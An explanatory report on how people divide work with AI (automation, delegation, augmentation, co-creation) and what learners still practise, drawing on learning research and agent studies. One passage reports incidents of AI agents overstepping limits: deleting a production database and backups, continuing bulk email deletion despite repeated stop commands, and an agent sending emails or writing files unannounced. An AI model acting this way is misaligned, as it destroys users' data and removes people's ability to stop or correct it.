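# Automation, Delegation, Augmentation and Co-creation: Who Controls the Work When People Use AI, and What Learners Still Do Themselves

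## Skill, performance and the meaning of control

Automation, delegation, augmentation and co-creation are four ways of dividing work between a person and an artificial intelligence (AI) system. They differ in how much of the work the person does and who makes the decisions. Someone who only wants a finished report or program can choose among them by speed, cost and quality. A learner also needs practice, since people normally acquire a skill by doing work that requires it. Research on these arrangements draws on the psychology of learning, decades of studies of automation in aviation and industry and, more recently, classroom studies and experiments with chatbots and AI agents (systems that plan and carry out several steps towards a goal, such as writing a program and testing it).

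*The Vibe-Check Protocol* (2026) describes a small classroom study in which Rojas-Galeano asked 20 students to complete programming tasks with AI and then extend the code without it. The students reported moderate to high confidence while the AI was helping, but many then struggled with even fairly simple extensions. One undergraduate had believed the code made sense until the second part: "trying to create it on your own shows you didn't fully get it." Many undergraduates also find it hard to extend programs they wrote entirely themselves, so a study of this size cannot settle how much of the trouble came from the AI. But nearly every study of AI and skill tries to measure this gap between what people can do with AI and what they can do without it.

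### Performance and learning

Psychologists distinguished learning from performance long before chatbots existed. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015), the standard review, defines performance as the temporary fluctuations in behaviour or knowledge that a teacher can observe during or immediately after practice. Learning is the relatively lasting change that lets someone keep a skill through a period of disuse and transfer it to situations unlike the one they practised in.

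Learning and performance can each occur without the other. In a 1930 experiment by Tolman and Honzik, rats that wandered a maze for ten days without a food reward made as many errors as rats that never got one. When food appeared on day 11, their errors fell at once to about the level of rats that had been rewarded all along, so they had been learning the maze before their behaviour showed it. In a 2007 study, Rohrer and Taylor taught people to calculate the volumes of four differently shaped objects. Some practised one shape at a time and others practised the shapes in mixed order. The one-at-a-time group solved more problems during practice, but the mixed group did better on a test a week later, so a teacher judging by practice scores alone would have chosen the worse schedule.

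The timing of the test matters too, because a difference in learning may not show up right away. Soderstrom and Bjork describe a study in which high school students learned French vocabulary either in one 30-minute session or in 10 minutes on each of three days. The two groups did about equally well on a test straight after the last session, but seven days later the students who had spread out their study recalled more.

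None of these experiments involved AI. When a learner works with an AI system, the score reflects the work of both. Assisted performance (how well someone does a task while AI is available) can therefore rise while unassisted performance (how well the same person does a comparable task without it) stays flat or falls. *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) reports an extreme case from a study in which people modified existing code with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. The work of one participant, P15, passed nine tests, but P15 scored zero on questions that required working out how the code functioned.

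*Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) reports a similar contrast across a whole class, in an operating systems course at Bar-Ilan University in Israel that allowed students to use AI on their programming exercises. On the second exercise, 99.4% of the students who went on to an examination scored 90 or more on the automatic tests of their programs. In the examination, students answered an AI examiner's typed questions about their own code on a locked-down computer, and their scores for the same exercise ranged from 15 to 93. The course did not check the AI examiner's grades against those of human examiners, so the exact scores are somewhat uncertain, but the automatic tests barely distinguished between students.

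Staff also could not have guessed from the code who understood it. One student submitted code with strong signs of machine-generated style, but explained it step by step and scored 92. Another student, who scored 69, could not explain a "break" statement (a command that ends a loop) in their own script and then said they had not written that line, though this does not prove an AI wrote it.

Explaining code is also easier than producing it again, so an oral examination tests only part of a skill. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) recommends a wider range of evidence, including tracing what a program does, locating a fault and handling a request for changes some time later. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, puts the ideal measure in symbols. Let K₀ be a person's capability without AI at the start and K₁ their capability without AI after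 a period of use, with both retention and new problems in the test. The change in skill is then

ΔK = K₁ − K₀.

The formula does not include the quality of the work the person produced with AI in between. A study that only compares essays or programs made with and without AI therefore does not measure what the formula defines.

### Offloading, over-reliance and two kinds of missing skill

Four terms recur in this research, and authors do not always keep them apart.

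Cognitive offloading means using something outside the head to do mental work a person would otherwise do unaided. A shopping list is offloading, and so is asking a chatbot for the exact form of a command. Participant P15 offloaded knowingly, explaining that Copilot handled the smaller tasks while P15 drew on knowledge of the larger picture. Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues (2026) write in *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education* that offloading frees capacity for higher-order reasoning but also makes a person's thinking depend on a technology and its designers' choices. Whether offloading harms a learner depends on which skill the learner is trying to build. Letting AI recall commands may do little harm to someone studying software design but a lot to someone studying the programming language itself.

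Over-reliance means either accepting AI output when it is wrong or using AI when doing the work oneself would serve one's goal better. For the first kind, Qadir and Mumtaz (2026), in *The Psychology of Learning from Machines*, borrow a distinction from automation research between commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong instruction, and omission errors, in which a person misses a problem that the system failed to flag. A student in *Is This Code Mine?* (2026), a study of students who built software with AI agents, described something close to an omission error. The tests kept passing and the features seemed to progress, but the agent had left some requirements undone. The second kind need not involve any mistake. A student who wants to learn integration over-relies on a chatbot by copying a correct solution from it, while an engineer who does the same to get that integral for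 a bridge calculation probably does not.

Deskilling means losing a skill through lack of practice. The classic account is Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". As Qadir and Mumtaz summarise it, automation weakened operators' skills through disuse and left them to monitor the machine, a task people perform poorly. Failure to acquire a skill means never learning it because AI did the work that would normally have taught it. For example, a first-year student whose assistant has fixed every bug so far has not learned to debug.

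People often confuse losing a skill with never having formed it. Emily Hammer, who teaches Middle Eastern languages and cultures at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that students are "actually losing skills". She may be right, but a student who cannot defend a term paper might have lost the ability to build an argument or might never have had it, and the failed defence doesn't show which. The difference does not depend on age or job title. Fan treats it as depending on both the person and the subject, so a professional programmer learning an unfamiliar library (a package of ready-made code) is still forming that skill.

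Evidence of deskilling has to begin with proof of an earlier skill, while evidence of failure to acquire a skill depends on a good estimate of what the learner would otherwise have learned. To take invented numbers, suppose an experienced programmer scores 80 on an unassisted test, hands most coding to AI for a year, and then scores 70. Without the first score, nobody could say that the programmer had lost any skill. If similar colleagues who kept coding by hand slipped from 80 to 78 over the same year, the change in practice accounts for about 8 of the 10 points. Now suppose a beginner works with AI for a term and goes from 20 to 35. ΔK is positive, so a before-and-after test shows progress. Only a comparison with similar beginners who did the work themselves, and who went from 20 to 50, would reveal that 15 points of learning are missing.

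### Five parts of control

Control over a piece of work has at least five parts: setting the goal, choosing the method, carrying out the steps, judging the result, and stopping or reversing the work. A person can keep some of them and give up others. Fan makes the related point that a learner can hold all the authority to decide and still hand over the thinking, while a system can make every choice and leave all the thinking to the learner. The two cases below come close to those extremes.

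| Part of control | A student directing a coding agent | A student using a tutoring program |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | The student decides what to build | The program picks the topic and the problem |
| Choosing the method | The student sketches the design, and the agent settles how to write the code | The student works out how to solve the problem |
| Carrying out the steps | The agent | The student |
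| Judging the result | The student, often by running the program | The program marks the answer |
| Stopping or reversing | The student can halt the agent or undo its changes | The student can quit or retry, within the program's rules |

By a simple count of decisions the first student has more control than the second. The second student gets more practice at solving problems.

Most of the students in *Is This Code Mine?* were in the first position. The most common theme in their comments was that the ideas, design and decisions belonged to them and the code belonged to the agent. One wrote: "I was the engineer of the construction, and the AI was the bricklayer". This comparison seems to overstate how well many of them understood the code. In other answers, 61% said they did not know where in the code each feature was, 58% disagreed that they could explain any part of it to a colleague, and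 55% said they could not modify it without the agent. These are self-reports rather than test results, though the students had no obvious reason to understate what they knew.

The figures also suggest that the five parts of control depend on one another. A student who cannot read the code can still run the program and see whether it appears to work, but will miss hidden faults. The student can discard the agent's changes but cannot repair them by hand. Formally, such a student has kept the last two parts of control. Viberg and colleagues list, among the conditions for meaningful human oversight of AI, that people's responsibilities should match their actual capacity for control, and here the two no longer match. A few students in *Is This Code Mine?* tried to keep more control. They approved every set of changes, made the agent plan and ask before deciding, or wrote part of the code by hand,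 though only the last of these takes back some of the carrying out.

### Comparing one way of working with another

Studies usually report the gap between two groups as an effect size, written as d or given in SD. This is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), people who wrote code with a chatbot's help scored more than 0.80 SD higher on understanding their own code than people whose agent wrote it, which is a large gap.

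The size of a gap between scores with and without AI does not show what caused it. In spring 2026 Roberto Serrano, an economist at Brown University, gave a take-home midterm on which 86 students averaged 96 out of 100. The average on the final, which students sat in person, was 48, as Gioino (2026) reports in *‘Humanity has chosen to become idiots’*. According to Aftermath, one student went from 100 to 19. Serrano's graders had found the same convoluted argument that ChatGPT produced in dozens of the midterm papers, which is good reason to think that many students used AI. It is much harder to say how much skill they lost by using it. The two exams differed, and another 27 students had dropped the course in between, 22 of them with perfect midterm scores. The finals of earlier years, which never averaged below 65, are a better comparison than the midterm, but this class was studying in the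 aftermath of a shooting on campus. The students who let AI do the midterm may also have been the ones who had learned least beforehand.

Random assignment deals with that last difficulty. The researcher uses a coin toss or a computer's random choice to decide who works in which way, so ability, motivation and earlier knowledge differ between the groups only by chance. If the groups' unassisted scores later differ by more than chance would produce, the difference must come from the assigned way of working.

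When learners choose how to use AI, their reasons for choosing get mixed up with the effects of the choice, a problem called confounding. For example, a class of 100 might have 50 strong students who would score 80 on an unassisted test however they used AI, and 50 weaker students who would score 60. If 40 of the strong students and 10 of the weaker ones ask the AI for explanations, and the rest ask for answers, the explanation-seekers will average 76 and the answer-seekers 64. The explanations did nothing to produce this 12-point gap, which exists because more of the strong students chose them. Assigning students at random would have given both groups an average of about 70.

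The same ambiguity appears in real data. In *Is This Code Mine?*, students who read more of the agent's code also reported knowing it better, with a correlation of 0.35 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Reading the code may well have helped. However, students' confidence in their own programming correlated more strongly with this reported knowledge, at 0.60, and confident programmers may find it easier to read what an agent writes. Testing skill at the start lets researchers compare students of similar ability, which removes part of the problem. Students may still differ in motivation or in how much they care about the subject, and researchers can only account for those differences if they measure them too.

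In a randomised experiment, a researcher can assign the form of AI help, but the learner still chooses how much thinking to do. Someone assigned a chatbot that gives only hints can click through them without thinking, while someone given full answers may check every line. Fan therefore distinguishes the assigned form of help from the share of the thinking that the learner does. Among the studies Fan reviewed, three experiments randomised the form of help, and none randomised the share of the thinking.

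## The four modes and what each leaves the learner to do

The four modes are forms of help in Fan's sense, and an invented assignment makes them easier to compare. A statistics student gets survey data on 300 people, with columns for hours of sleep, hours of paid work and exam marks, and must report in two pages whether people who sleep more get better marks. Fifteen people left the sleep question blank, and whoever entered the data typed 99 for each. If everyone else slept 7 hours on average, software that treats 99 as hours of sleep will calculate an overall average of 11.6 hours.

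### Definitions and control

In automation, the system carries out a task as set up in advance, without a human decision each time. In delegation, a person hands over a particular task or goal, the system decides how to do it, and the person accepts, rejects or corrects the result. In augmentation, the person does the task and makes the decisions, while the system supplies information, explanations, hints or criticism. In co-creation, the person and the system both contribute to the same piece of work, in turn or at the same time, and the lead can pass between them.

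| Part of control | Automation | Delegation | Augmentation | Co-creation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | The person, once, at set-up | The person, afresh for each task | The person | The person starts, and both may reshape it |
| Choosing the method | The person at set-up, or the system | The system, within any limits the person sets | The person, perhaps after advice | Whoever has the lead |
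| Carrying out the steps | The system | The system | The person | Both |
| Judging the result | Nobody on an ordinary run | The person, when the result arrives | The person, with criticism from the system | Both, usually with the last word to the person |
| Stopping or reversing | The person can switch the arrangement off | The person can halt the run or reject the result | The person can ignore the advice | The person can stop the system or undo its changes |
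| When the person can intervene | Before the first run, or after noticing a problem | Before the start, at review, and sometimes during the run | At any time | At any time |

In both delegation and augmentation, the person sets the goal and decides whether the result is good enough. The two modes differ in who chooses the method and carries out the steps, and those two skills are most of what a statistics course is meant to teach.

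The four modes differ in more than how much of the work AI does. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of what people want to hand to AI agents, separates how much of a task the AI does, how involved the person stays and who directs the activity. People who wanted AI to lead also tended to want more automation, but wanting to collaborate with AI did not predict wanting more automation. Someone can want AI to do much of the work and still want to stay involved.

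A person who has the right to stop a system may still be unable to if it acts too fast or ignores the command. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 695 publicly reported incidents. In one, a coding agent deleted a production database and its backups in about nine seconds. In another, an agent that was deleting a user's emails in bulk continued despite repeated commands to stop. The paper concludes that what people can see, stop and undo depends on how much the agent does between points of human involvement. Whoever sets up the agent decides that, so people using the same model can differ in whether they have control. Because the incidents are failures that made the news, they don't show how common such cases are.

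### One report, done four ways

Automation in this sense requires a recurring task, so a student cannot automate a single assignment. In the automation column below, the course releases a similar file every Monday, and the student has set up an AI system to fetch it, analyse it and submit a report.

| Step | Automation | Delegation | Augmentation | Co-creation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | Student, once for all the weeks | Student, in the request | Student | Student and AI, each revising the other's version |
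| Picking the method | Student at set-up, or the AI | AI | Student, perhaps after asking about the options | Whoever has the lead at that point |
| Writing the code | AI | AI | Student | Both |
| Checking the code | Nobody in an ordinary week | AI runs tests, then the student reviews | Student, with the AI pointing out possible faults | Both |
| Interpreting the result | AI | AI proposes a reading, and the student accepts or rejects it | Student | Both |
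| Writing the text | AI | AI | Student, with comments from the AI | Both |

### Automation and delegation

A student who opens the new file each Monday, asks an agent to analyse it and reads the report before submitting it is delegating, even if the request is word for word the same every week. Scheduling the request and letting the report go straight to the course website is automation, even if the software is the same. *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) uses "automation" for both, because it applies the term to any task that an AI system completes by itself, including the decision. The distinction matters to learners because delegation gives them a chance to frame the question and judge the answer every time, rather than only at the start.

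Who starts the handover of work also affects how people feel about it. Earlier work by Adam and colleagues, cited in *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), found that users felt more in control and more satisfied when they started it themselves, and could react against it when the system did. The students in *Assistant or Actor?*, who used a general-purpose agent called OpenClaw, described surprise and confusion when it wrote files or sent emails without warning. An agent that starts work under a general permission has moved from delegation towards automation, whether or not its user intended this.

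Setting up an automation can teach a student a good deal, because they have to think about what next month's file might contain. A student who writes the analysis program without help will practise much of the course in the first week, but will have nothing left to practise after that. Irons and colleagues advise against full automation when workers need to stay able to do the task by hand. The research they review also suggests that automating the gathering of information can improve a person's grasp of the situation, while automating the decision weakens it. A student who automates only the Monday download therefore loses very little practice.

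Over-reliance on an automation usually takes the form of an omission error. The system treats the 99s as hours in every file that contains them, and nobody notices because the system gives no warning and nobody is checking. When the student has to step in, they may have forgotten how to do the analysis, or they may never have learned because the AI wrote the program. *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities* (2025) calls both outcomes deskilling.

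When students delegate, they practise only stating a problem and judging somebody else's answer to it. Working statisticians need both skills, but judging can mean anything from rerunning the code line by line to glancing at a graph. An agent of late 2026 might well notice the 99s, drop them and say so in a footnote. The report is then correct, but a student who skips the footnote still does not know that survey files use such codes. The typical harm from delegation is therefore that students do not acquire the skill they delegated.

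It also weakens the one part of control that delegation is supposed to leave with the person. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns of a future in which people can hand work over but cannot accurately judge the outcome. It suggests that experts accompany each verdict with a detailed rationale or a "pre-mortem", a list of ways the work might fail. For the statistics student, this could mean writing down, before accepting the report, how the link between sleep and marks might be an error. Anyone who has met missing-value codes before would put them near the top of that list, but a beginner might not think of them at all, so the remedy seems to suit experts better.

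*Intelligent AI Delegation* has a separate proposal for junior staff, whose training tasks are among the most likely to go to agents. It suggests assigning work partly by what each junior needs to learn. The agent would share the task and supply templates and skeletons, then withdraw this support as the junior became proficient. In the terms above, the junior would begin in co-creation and end up working alone, without going through delegation. The paper proposes this design but reports no trial of it.

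Experienced programmers mostly keep the decisions at the start and end of a task and delegate the coding and testing in between. Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, surveyed 242 people in August and September 2026, of whom 171 used coding agents at least monthly. Of these users, 83% said that deciding what a task must achieve belongs wholly or mainly to the human, and 86% said the same of the final judgement that a change is ready to ship. Two thirds gave the writing and testing of code wholly or mainly to the agent. They disagreed on who should review a change for gaps and risks, with 36% saying the human, 36% the agent and 28% both about equally.

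The researchers recruited respondents through their own networks and LinkedIn rather than sampling a defined population, and 63% of those who named a country worked in Germany, so the percentages are rough. The respondents' experience matters more for learners. Half held senior roles and most had long professional experience, so they had already spent years doing the middle of the task themselves before handing it over. A student who divides the work the same way has to judge the result without that experience.

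### Supervising an agent that works for hours

A person could hand a question to an early chatbot in seconds and wait for the answer. An agent in late 2026 may work for hours without further prompting. *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) quotes a programmer whose agents run "for days without interruption". The paper sets out to describe the work left for the person supervising such agents.

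Park and colleagues started from the engineer Thomas Sheridan's five stages of supervising autopilots and industrial robots: planning, teaching the machine, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from what happened. They watched 19 experienced developers use their usual coding agents on tasks from their own projects, for about 40 minutes each, and then asked the developers to draw how they supervise. The drawings and observations yielded seven stages, which the statistics student would go through as follows.

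- Plan: the student writes down the question, the limits (two pages, take account of paid work) and what counts as finished. Sheridan's supervisor then had to translate the plan into commands. An AI agent can act on the plan itself, so, as one developer put it, "the planning itself was the teaching".
- Monitor: the student follows the agent's steps as they appear and may send a correction without stopping it.
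- Wait: the student does something else. Sheridan had no such stage. One developer used the time to plan the next job for an agent, and another sometimes watched YouTube.
- Review: the student compares the finished report with what they wanted, and runs or reads the code.
- Teach: if something is wrong, the student explains the fault and the agent tries again.
- Manual fix: alternatively, the student corrects it by hand, which developers did when that was quicker than explaining.
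- Update assets: the student may add a line to the agent's permanent instructions, such as "99 means no answer", so that the same fault does not recur.

The last of these stages turns a piece of delegation into automation, because a correction that the student would have had to make every week becomes a standing rule. Some developers go further and install hooks, small programs that run at fixed points in the agent's work, for example to test the code after every edit. One of them explained that an agent can stop following written guidance as a session grows long, but a hook "fires every time whether the model thinks it's relevant or not".

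Developers also delegate some of the judging to AI. One ran separate AI reviews for security, gaps in the tests and needless complexity. Others had one agent criticise another's work and send it back until it found no more faults. Many still checked the result themselves afterwards because they thought people and agents catch different errors. If the checks run automatically and nobody looks at the work before it takes effect, the arrangement is closer to automation than to delegation.

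Park and colleagues examined 102 Reddit threads by developers, written between May and August 2026, to see how far the seven stages applied outside their own sessions. Of the 1,114 passages about supervision they marked in a sample of 30 threads, 366 were about reviewing, 230 about updating assets, 204 about planning and only 40 about fixing things by hand. These counts suggest that people who supervise agents discuss specifying and checking far more than writing code. They do not show how people divide their time, because they only measure what people wrote about, and the researchers had picked the threads with the most talk of supervision.

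A learner in this position would get plenty of practice at specifying and checking, some at explaining faults, and very little at doing the analysis. Several developers worried about how this affected them. One regularly rewrites a risky piece of code without the agent, "just to keep the map in my head". In the survey by Ververs and colleagues, a respondent wanted to keep doing some work alone, seeing it as the only way to keep improving and stay able to judge an agent's output. Neither study tested whether such habits preserve skill, though both people seem right that the ability to review has to be developed somehow.

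### Augmentation and co-creation

Augmentation is help with one's own work, and co-creation is shared authorship. If deleting everything the AI wrote would leave a complete report, backed by the student's own code, the AI augmented the student's work. If parts of the report would be missing, the student and the AI co-created it.

Irons and colleagues instead distinguish augmentation from collaboration by how the human and the AI interact. In augmentation, information flows one way, from the AI to the human. In collaboration, the two communicate in both directions, each round builds on the one before, and both adapt what they do in response. A student who spends an hour arguing with a chatbot about their own regression might be collaborating under this definition, but judged by authorship this is still augmentation, provided that the student writes every line and makes every choice. Authorship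 is the better test for questions about learning because it is based on who did the work, and a student can have a long conversation with an AI however they divide the work.

A student with an augmenting AI goes through all six steps of the report. They might plot the hours of sleep, see a row of points at 99 and ask the chatbot what could produce that. The chatbot explains missing-value codes, and the student decides to exclude those people and writes the code to do it. The student loses some practice at puzzling out an odd result, but learns about missing-value codes when they need them and uses that knowledge.

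In this mode, a student can gradually hand over more of the work, asking first for a hint about the method, then for the line of code, and then for a sentence to explain it. They still decide what goes into the report, but only by approving what the AI suggests. The error to expect is one of commission, in which the student accepts a bad suggestion because it came with a confident explanation. A student who gets each hint before trying anything may also never learn to begin an analysis alone.

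*Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) classifies some 8,400 scenarios of what could go wrong when workplaces use AI agents. About a fifth concern the erosion of people's capabilities, and 97% of those arise under augmentation rather than automation. This suggests that keeping a human involved does not by itself keep the human skilled, but it does not show that augmentation is the worst of the four modes for skill. The scenarios describe possible harms, not measured losses of skill, and the paper sorts them into only two modes. Under its "automation", the agent has replaced the worker entirely, so there is no worker whose skill could fade, and the dominant risks fall on the organisation, such as financial losses. Its "augmentation" covers any arrangement in which the agent assists a human who stays in the job, which probably includes much of what this section calls delegation.

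In co-creation, the statistics student might clean the data and draft the question. The AI fits a model and proposes looking separately at people with long working hours. The student rewrites the question around that idea, and the AI drafts the results. The student then redrafts half of them and adds a paragraph on what the data cannot show. The lead passes between them several times. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of studies of people working with agents, calls this pattern co-delegation, because either side may assign work to the other, and finds it mostly in co-creative settings.

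Students practise the parts of the work they take on, and people tend to take on the parts they can already do. A confident writer who fears statistics can spend the whole term polishing paragraphs while the AI fits the models. That student may contribute to every report and still finish the course unable to run a regression. The student and the AI can also leave something unchecked. For example, the student may assume that the AI dealt with odd values when it fitted the model, while the AI works from a file the student described as clean.

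Experienced developers most often prefer to work closely with an AI agent when a task is unfamiliar. Ververs and colleagues asked respondents to choose between a clean division of labour, with hand-offs they could inspect, and working hand in hand with the agent, which requires continuous attention. For a familiar task with an easily checked result, 34% of agent users leaned towards working hand in hand. For an unfamiliar and subtle task, 78% did. Many explained that they wanted to understand the code or the requirements, and some that they wanted to learn. These are stated preferences, and at least one respondent wanted no collaboration at all ("0% collab 100% divide"). But most of these developers seem to see close involvement as the way to understand something new, and nearly every task is new to a beginner.

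### How designers took over from an agent, and when they stopped it

*When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the closest record of co-creation as it happens. The researchers built an agent called CLEO that works inside Figma, a program for designing web pages and apps. Designers can watch each element appear and change it while the agent is still working. Twelve professional designers used CLEO for two tasks: filling an empty section of an existing website in 30 minutes, and designing a start-up's web page from scratch in 40. Two days after the first session, the designers watched recordings of themselves and explained what they had been doing and why.

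The researchers divided the sessions into 255 turns, each covering everything the agent did in response to one request. The shares below add up to more than 100% because the designers could do several things during a single turn.

| What the designer did while the agent worked | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| Watched without intervening | 70.20% |
| Left the agent alone and attended to something else | 69.41% |
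| Worked directly on the design at the same time | 33.73% |
| Gave spoken guidance or a new task | 26.67% |
| Stopped the agent | 7.06% |

Designers still delegated much of the work, even with a tool built for working together. In 29.8% of turns the designer just left the agent to work on its own, and in another 14.1% the designer just watched. The designer and the agent took turns leading within a single session, so "co-creation" describes a period of work better than a piece of software.

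When designers did join in, some completed a part that the agent had not yet reached while it worked on another. Some copied its unfinished design and developed the copy separately. Others edited the same element as the agent, often to show it a change that was hard to put into words. The two most common reasons for any kind of intervention were that the quality of the agent's work had dropped and that the designer had thought of a new task for it, each in 15.3% of turns. In 14.5% the designer wanted to see or use a result sooner, and in 10.6% the agent had misread the request. Watching the agent gave the designer a new idea in only 4.3%.

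Designers stopped the agent in about 18 of the 255 turns. The triggers were misread requests, poor quality and new tasks, but these could also lead designers to give spoken guidance. Designers tended to stop the agent when they did not know how to correct it or believed it could not do the task whatever they said. Some let a problem pass because they were busy and correcting the agent seemed a burden.

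Almost all of these choices drew on knowledge that a beginner lacks. A designer has to recognize good work to notice that quality has dropped, and has to be able to do the work to take over part of it. Designers who did not yet know what the agent could do often watched it from start to finish, and held back even when something prompted them to step in. Learners would presumably hold back more often, but Son and colleagues studied designers with an average of 4.2 years of professional experience, not learners, and did not measure whether anyone's skill changed.

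The software also affected whether designers intervened. In an earlier session with ten other designers, Son and colleagues used a version of the agent that could not distinguish a person's changes from its own. It sometimes undid or misread what the designers had just done, and those who ran into this stopped intervening, even though they were still free to edit the page.

### Where the labels come from

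Nobody seems to have proposed these four labels together as one scheme. They come from separate bodies of research, and researchers use all of them more loosely than they are defined above.

"Automation" comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Sheridan and Verplank described ten levels of it in 1978, from fully manual work to a machine that needs no human. As *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) recounts, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens later distinguished four functions that a machine can take over, each to a different degree: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out.

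"Delegation" has roots in the theory of principals and agents, in which one party acts on behalf of another. The survey *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (2025) credits the idea to the political scientists Kiewiet and McCubbins. It limits delegation to instructions that a person gives at the outset and classifies continuous feedback as supervision. In information systems research, Baird and Maruping (2021) published a framework for delegation to and from software agents. *Agentic Relationship Dynamics in Human-AI Collaboration* (Svensson and Keller, 2024) applied that framework to agents based on GPT models.

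For "augmentation", Irons and colleagues cite the management scholars Raisch and Krakowski, along with other work on AI that supports a human decision-maker. Shneiderman made a related argument in human-computer interaction, that a high level of automation can coexist with a high level of human control. Usage of the term varies widely. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) counts even an equal partnership between worker and agent as augmentation, which would be co-creation in this report.

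"Co-creation" is a term from research on design and creative work. Zhang, Wang and Yi (2025) reviewed 134 papers in *Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation* and placed co-creation at the intersection of human-computer interaction and computational creativity, the study of software that makes creative work. They require the person and the AI to each make a distinct contribution, and they exclude purely analytical tasks and routine automation such as spell checking. By their definition, the student and the AI could co-create the text of the statistics report but not the regression behind it. *Architecting Human-AI Cocreation for Technical Services* (2025) uses the term more broadly, to cover six modes of increasing machine autonomy.

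Two schemes come close to these four modes. Möllers, Berger and Klein, in *Contrasting Human-AI Workplace Relationship Configurations*, seek a common understanding of terms including automation, augmentation, delegation and collaboration. Dakan and Feller (2025), in *The AI Fluency Framework*, written with the AI company Anthropic, name three modes: automation, augmentation and agency. By "automation" they mean that AI executes specific tasks on a person's instruction, which this report calls delegation. By "agency" they mean that a person configures AI to perform future tasks independently, which is much closer to what this report calls automation. They use "delegation" for the skill of deciding whether, when and how to use AI.

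## Other ways of dividing control, and cases the four modes do not fit

### Levels of automation

Many older schemes place arrangements on a single scale, from the human doing everything to the machine doing everything. The best-known scale has ten levels and comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people control underwater vehicles remotely. The table applies those levels to one decision from the statistics report, which is what to do about the 15 people whose missing answers appear as 99.

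| Level | What the computer does about the 99s |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help |
| 2 | Lists every way of treating them |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one, such as dropping those 15 people |
| 5 | Drops them if the student approves |
| 6 | Drops them unless the student objects within a set time |
| 7 | Drops them, then tells the student |
| 8 | Drops them, and tells the student only if asked |
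| 9 | Drops them, and tells the student only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the student |

The scale works well for a single decision. At levels 2 to 4 the computer augments the student's work, and from level 7 upwards it acts alone. But even a two-page report involves dozens of decisions. An agent given the whole job might drop the 99s and mention it in a footnote (level 7), pick a regression and explain the choice only if asked (level 8), and wait for approval before submitting (level 5). That single act of delegation would span three levels. Co-creation is even harder to place, because who leads changes from one decision to the next.

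The levels also show who decides, but not how much thinking the decision takes. The student has the final say at levels 1 to 5, but only at level 1 must they think of the options themselves. At level 2 they have to weigh up the options, and by level 5 they only need to agree.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) replaced the single level of automation with a separate level for each of four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. Suppose the student's software downloads the file every Monday, looks for odd values and submits the finished report, but the student fits the model and decides what it means. The software would rate high on gathering and acting, in the middle on analysis, and low on deciding. These four ratings describe the arrangement better than "automation" or "augmentation"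 would.

Parasuraman and colleagues judge a design mainly by its consequences for human performance, and a design that suits an operator may not suit a learner. When a computer does the analysis, an experienced operator may lose little, but a statistics student misses much of what the course is meant to teach.

### Shneiderman's two dimensions

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, rejects the assumption that more automation must mean less human control. Shneiderman quotes even Sheridan as surprised that people had taken the ten levels "more seriously than were expected". Shneiderman puts the two on separate axes, human control and computer automation. A modern camera is high on both, because it sets the focus and exposure while the photographer chooses the picture. An airbag is high on automation and low on control, because nobody has time to intervene in a crash.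 Playing the piano is high on control and low on automation, and a mousetrap is low on both.

Shneiderman recommends high control with high automation for complex, poorly understood tasks, but high control with low automation for building competence. People who want to master the piano or ride a bicycle mostly want to act independently, because "the goal is in the doing", though they may use a computer for training or guidance. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) restates the framework and also makes the right balance depend on context, including where human learning matters most.

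Some evidence suggests that automation can give people more say over their work. In *Automation in Human-Machine Networks*, Følstad, Engen and colleagues (2017) studied projects on air traffic management, public crisis management and crowd evacuation. The air traffic researchers hoped to automate the smaller decisions so that controllers could concentrate on the larger ones. The study drew on interviews, workshops and focus groups with 24 people, only six of them end-users. Much of their testimony concerned what a system might do rather than what it had done. The study shows that designers aim to combine high automation with high human control, but not how often they succeed. A trainee controller might need practice at the small decisions before taking on the large ones.

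Researchers sometimes disagree about where a tool belongs on the two axes. Shneiderman describes spell checking as automation that preserves the user's control. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review that covers the same framework, rates a word processor with a spell-checker low on both. Alfredo, Echeverria and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Centred Learning Analytics and AI in Education*, apply the axes to educational software. They rate automated grading high on automation and low on control, and give high ratings on both to systems that recommend material while helping students manage their own learning. They also note that one system can combine several levels, depending on the task and the user.

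"Human control" covers both directing the work and doing it, which is the larger problem for questions about learning. A student who directs a coding agent without understanding its code still scores high on both axes.

Shneiderman would probably also object to co-creation as a mode, because he has argued that computers are not teammates or collaborators and should only support what people do. Part of his concern is that people should stay clearly responsible for the result. But a person can co-create a report with an AI and still be responsible for all of it.

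### Schemes for AI agents and for teachers

The Human Agency Scale, from *Future of Work with AI Agents*, ranks tasks by how much human involvement they need. At H1 the agent handles the task alone, and at H2 it needs minimal human input. At H3 the human and the agent work as equal partners and outperform either alone. At H4 the agent needs human input to succeed, and at H5 it cannot function without continuous human involvement. H1 and H2 correspond to automation, and H3 to H5 correspond to augmentation. On this scale, a higher level is not inherently better.

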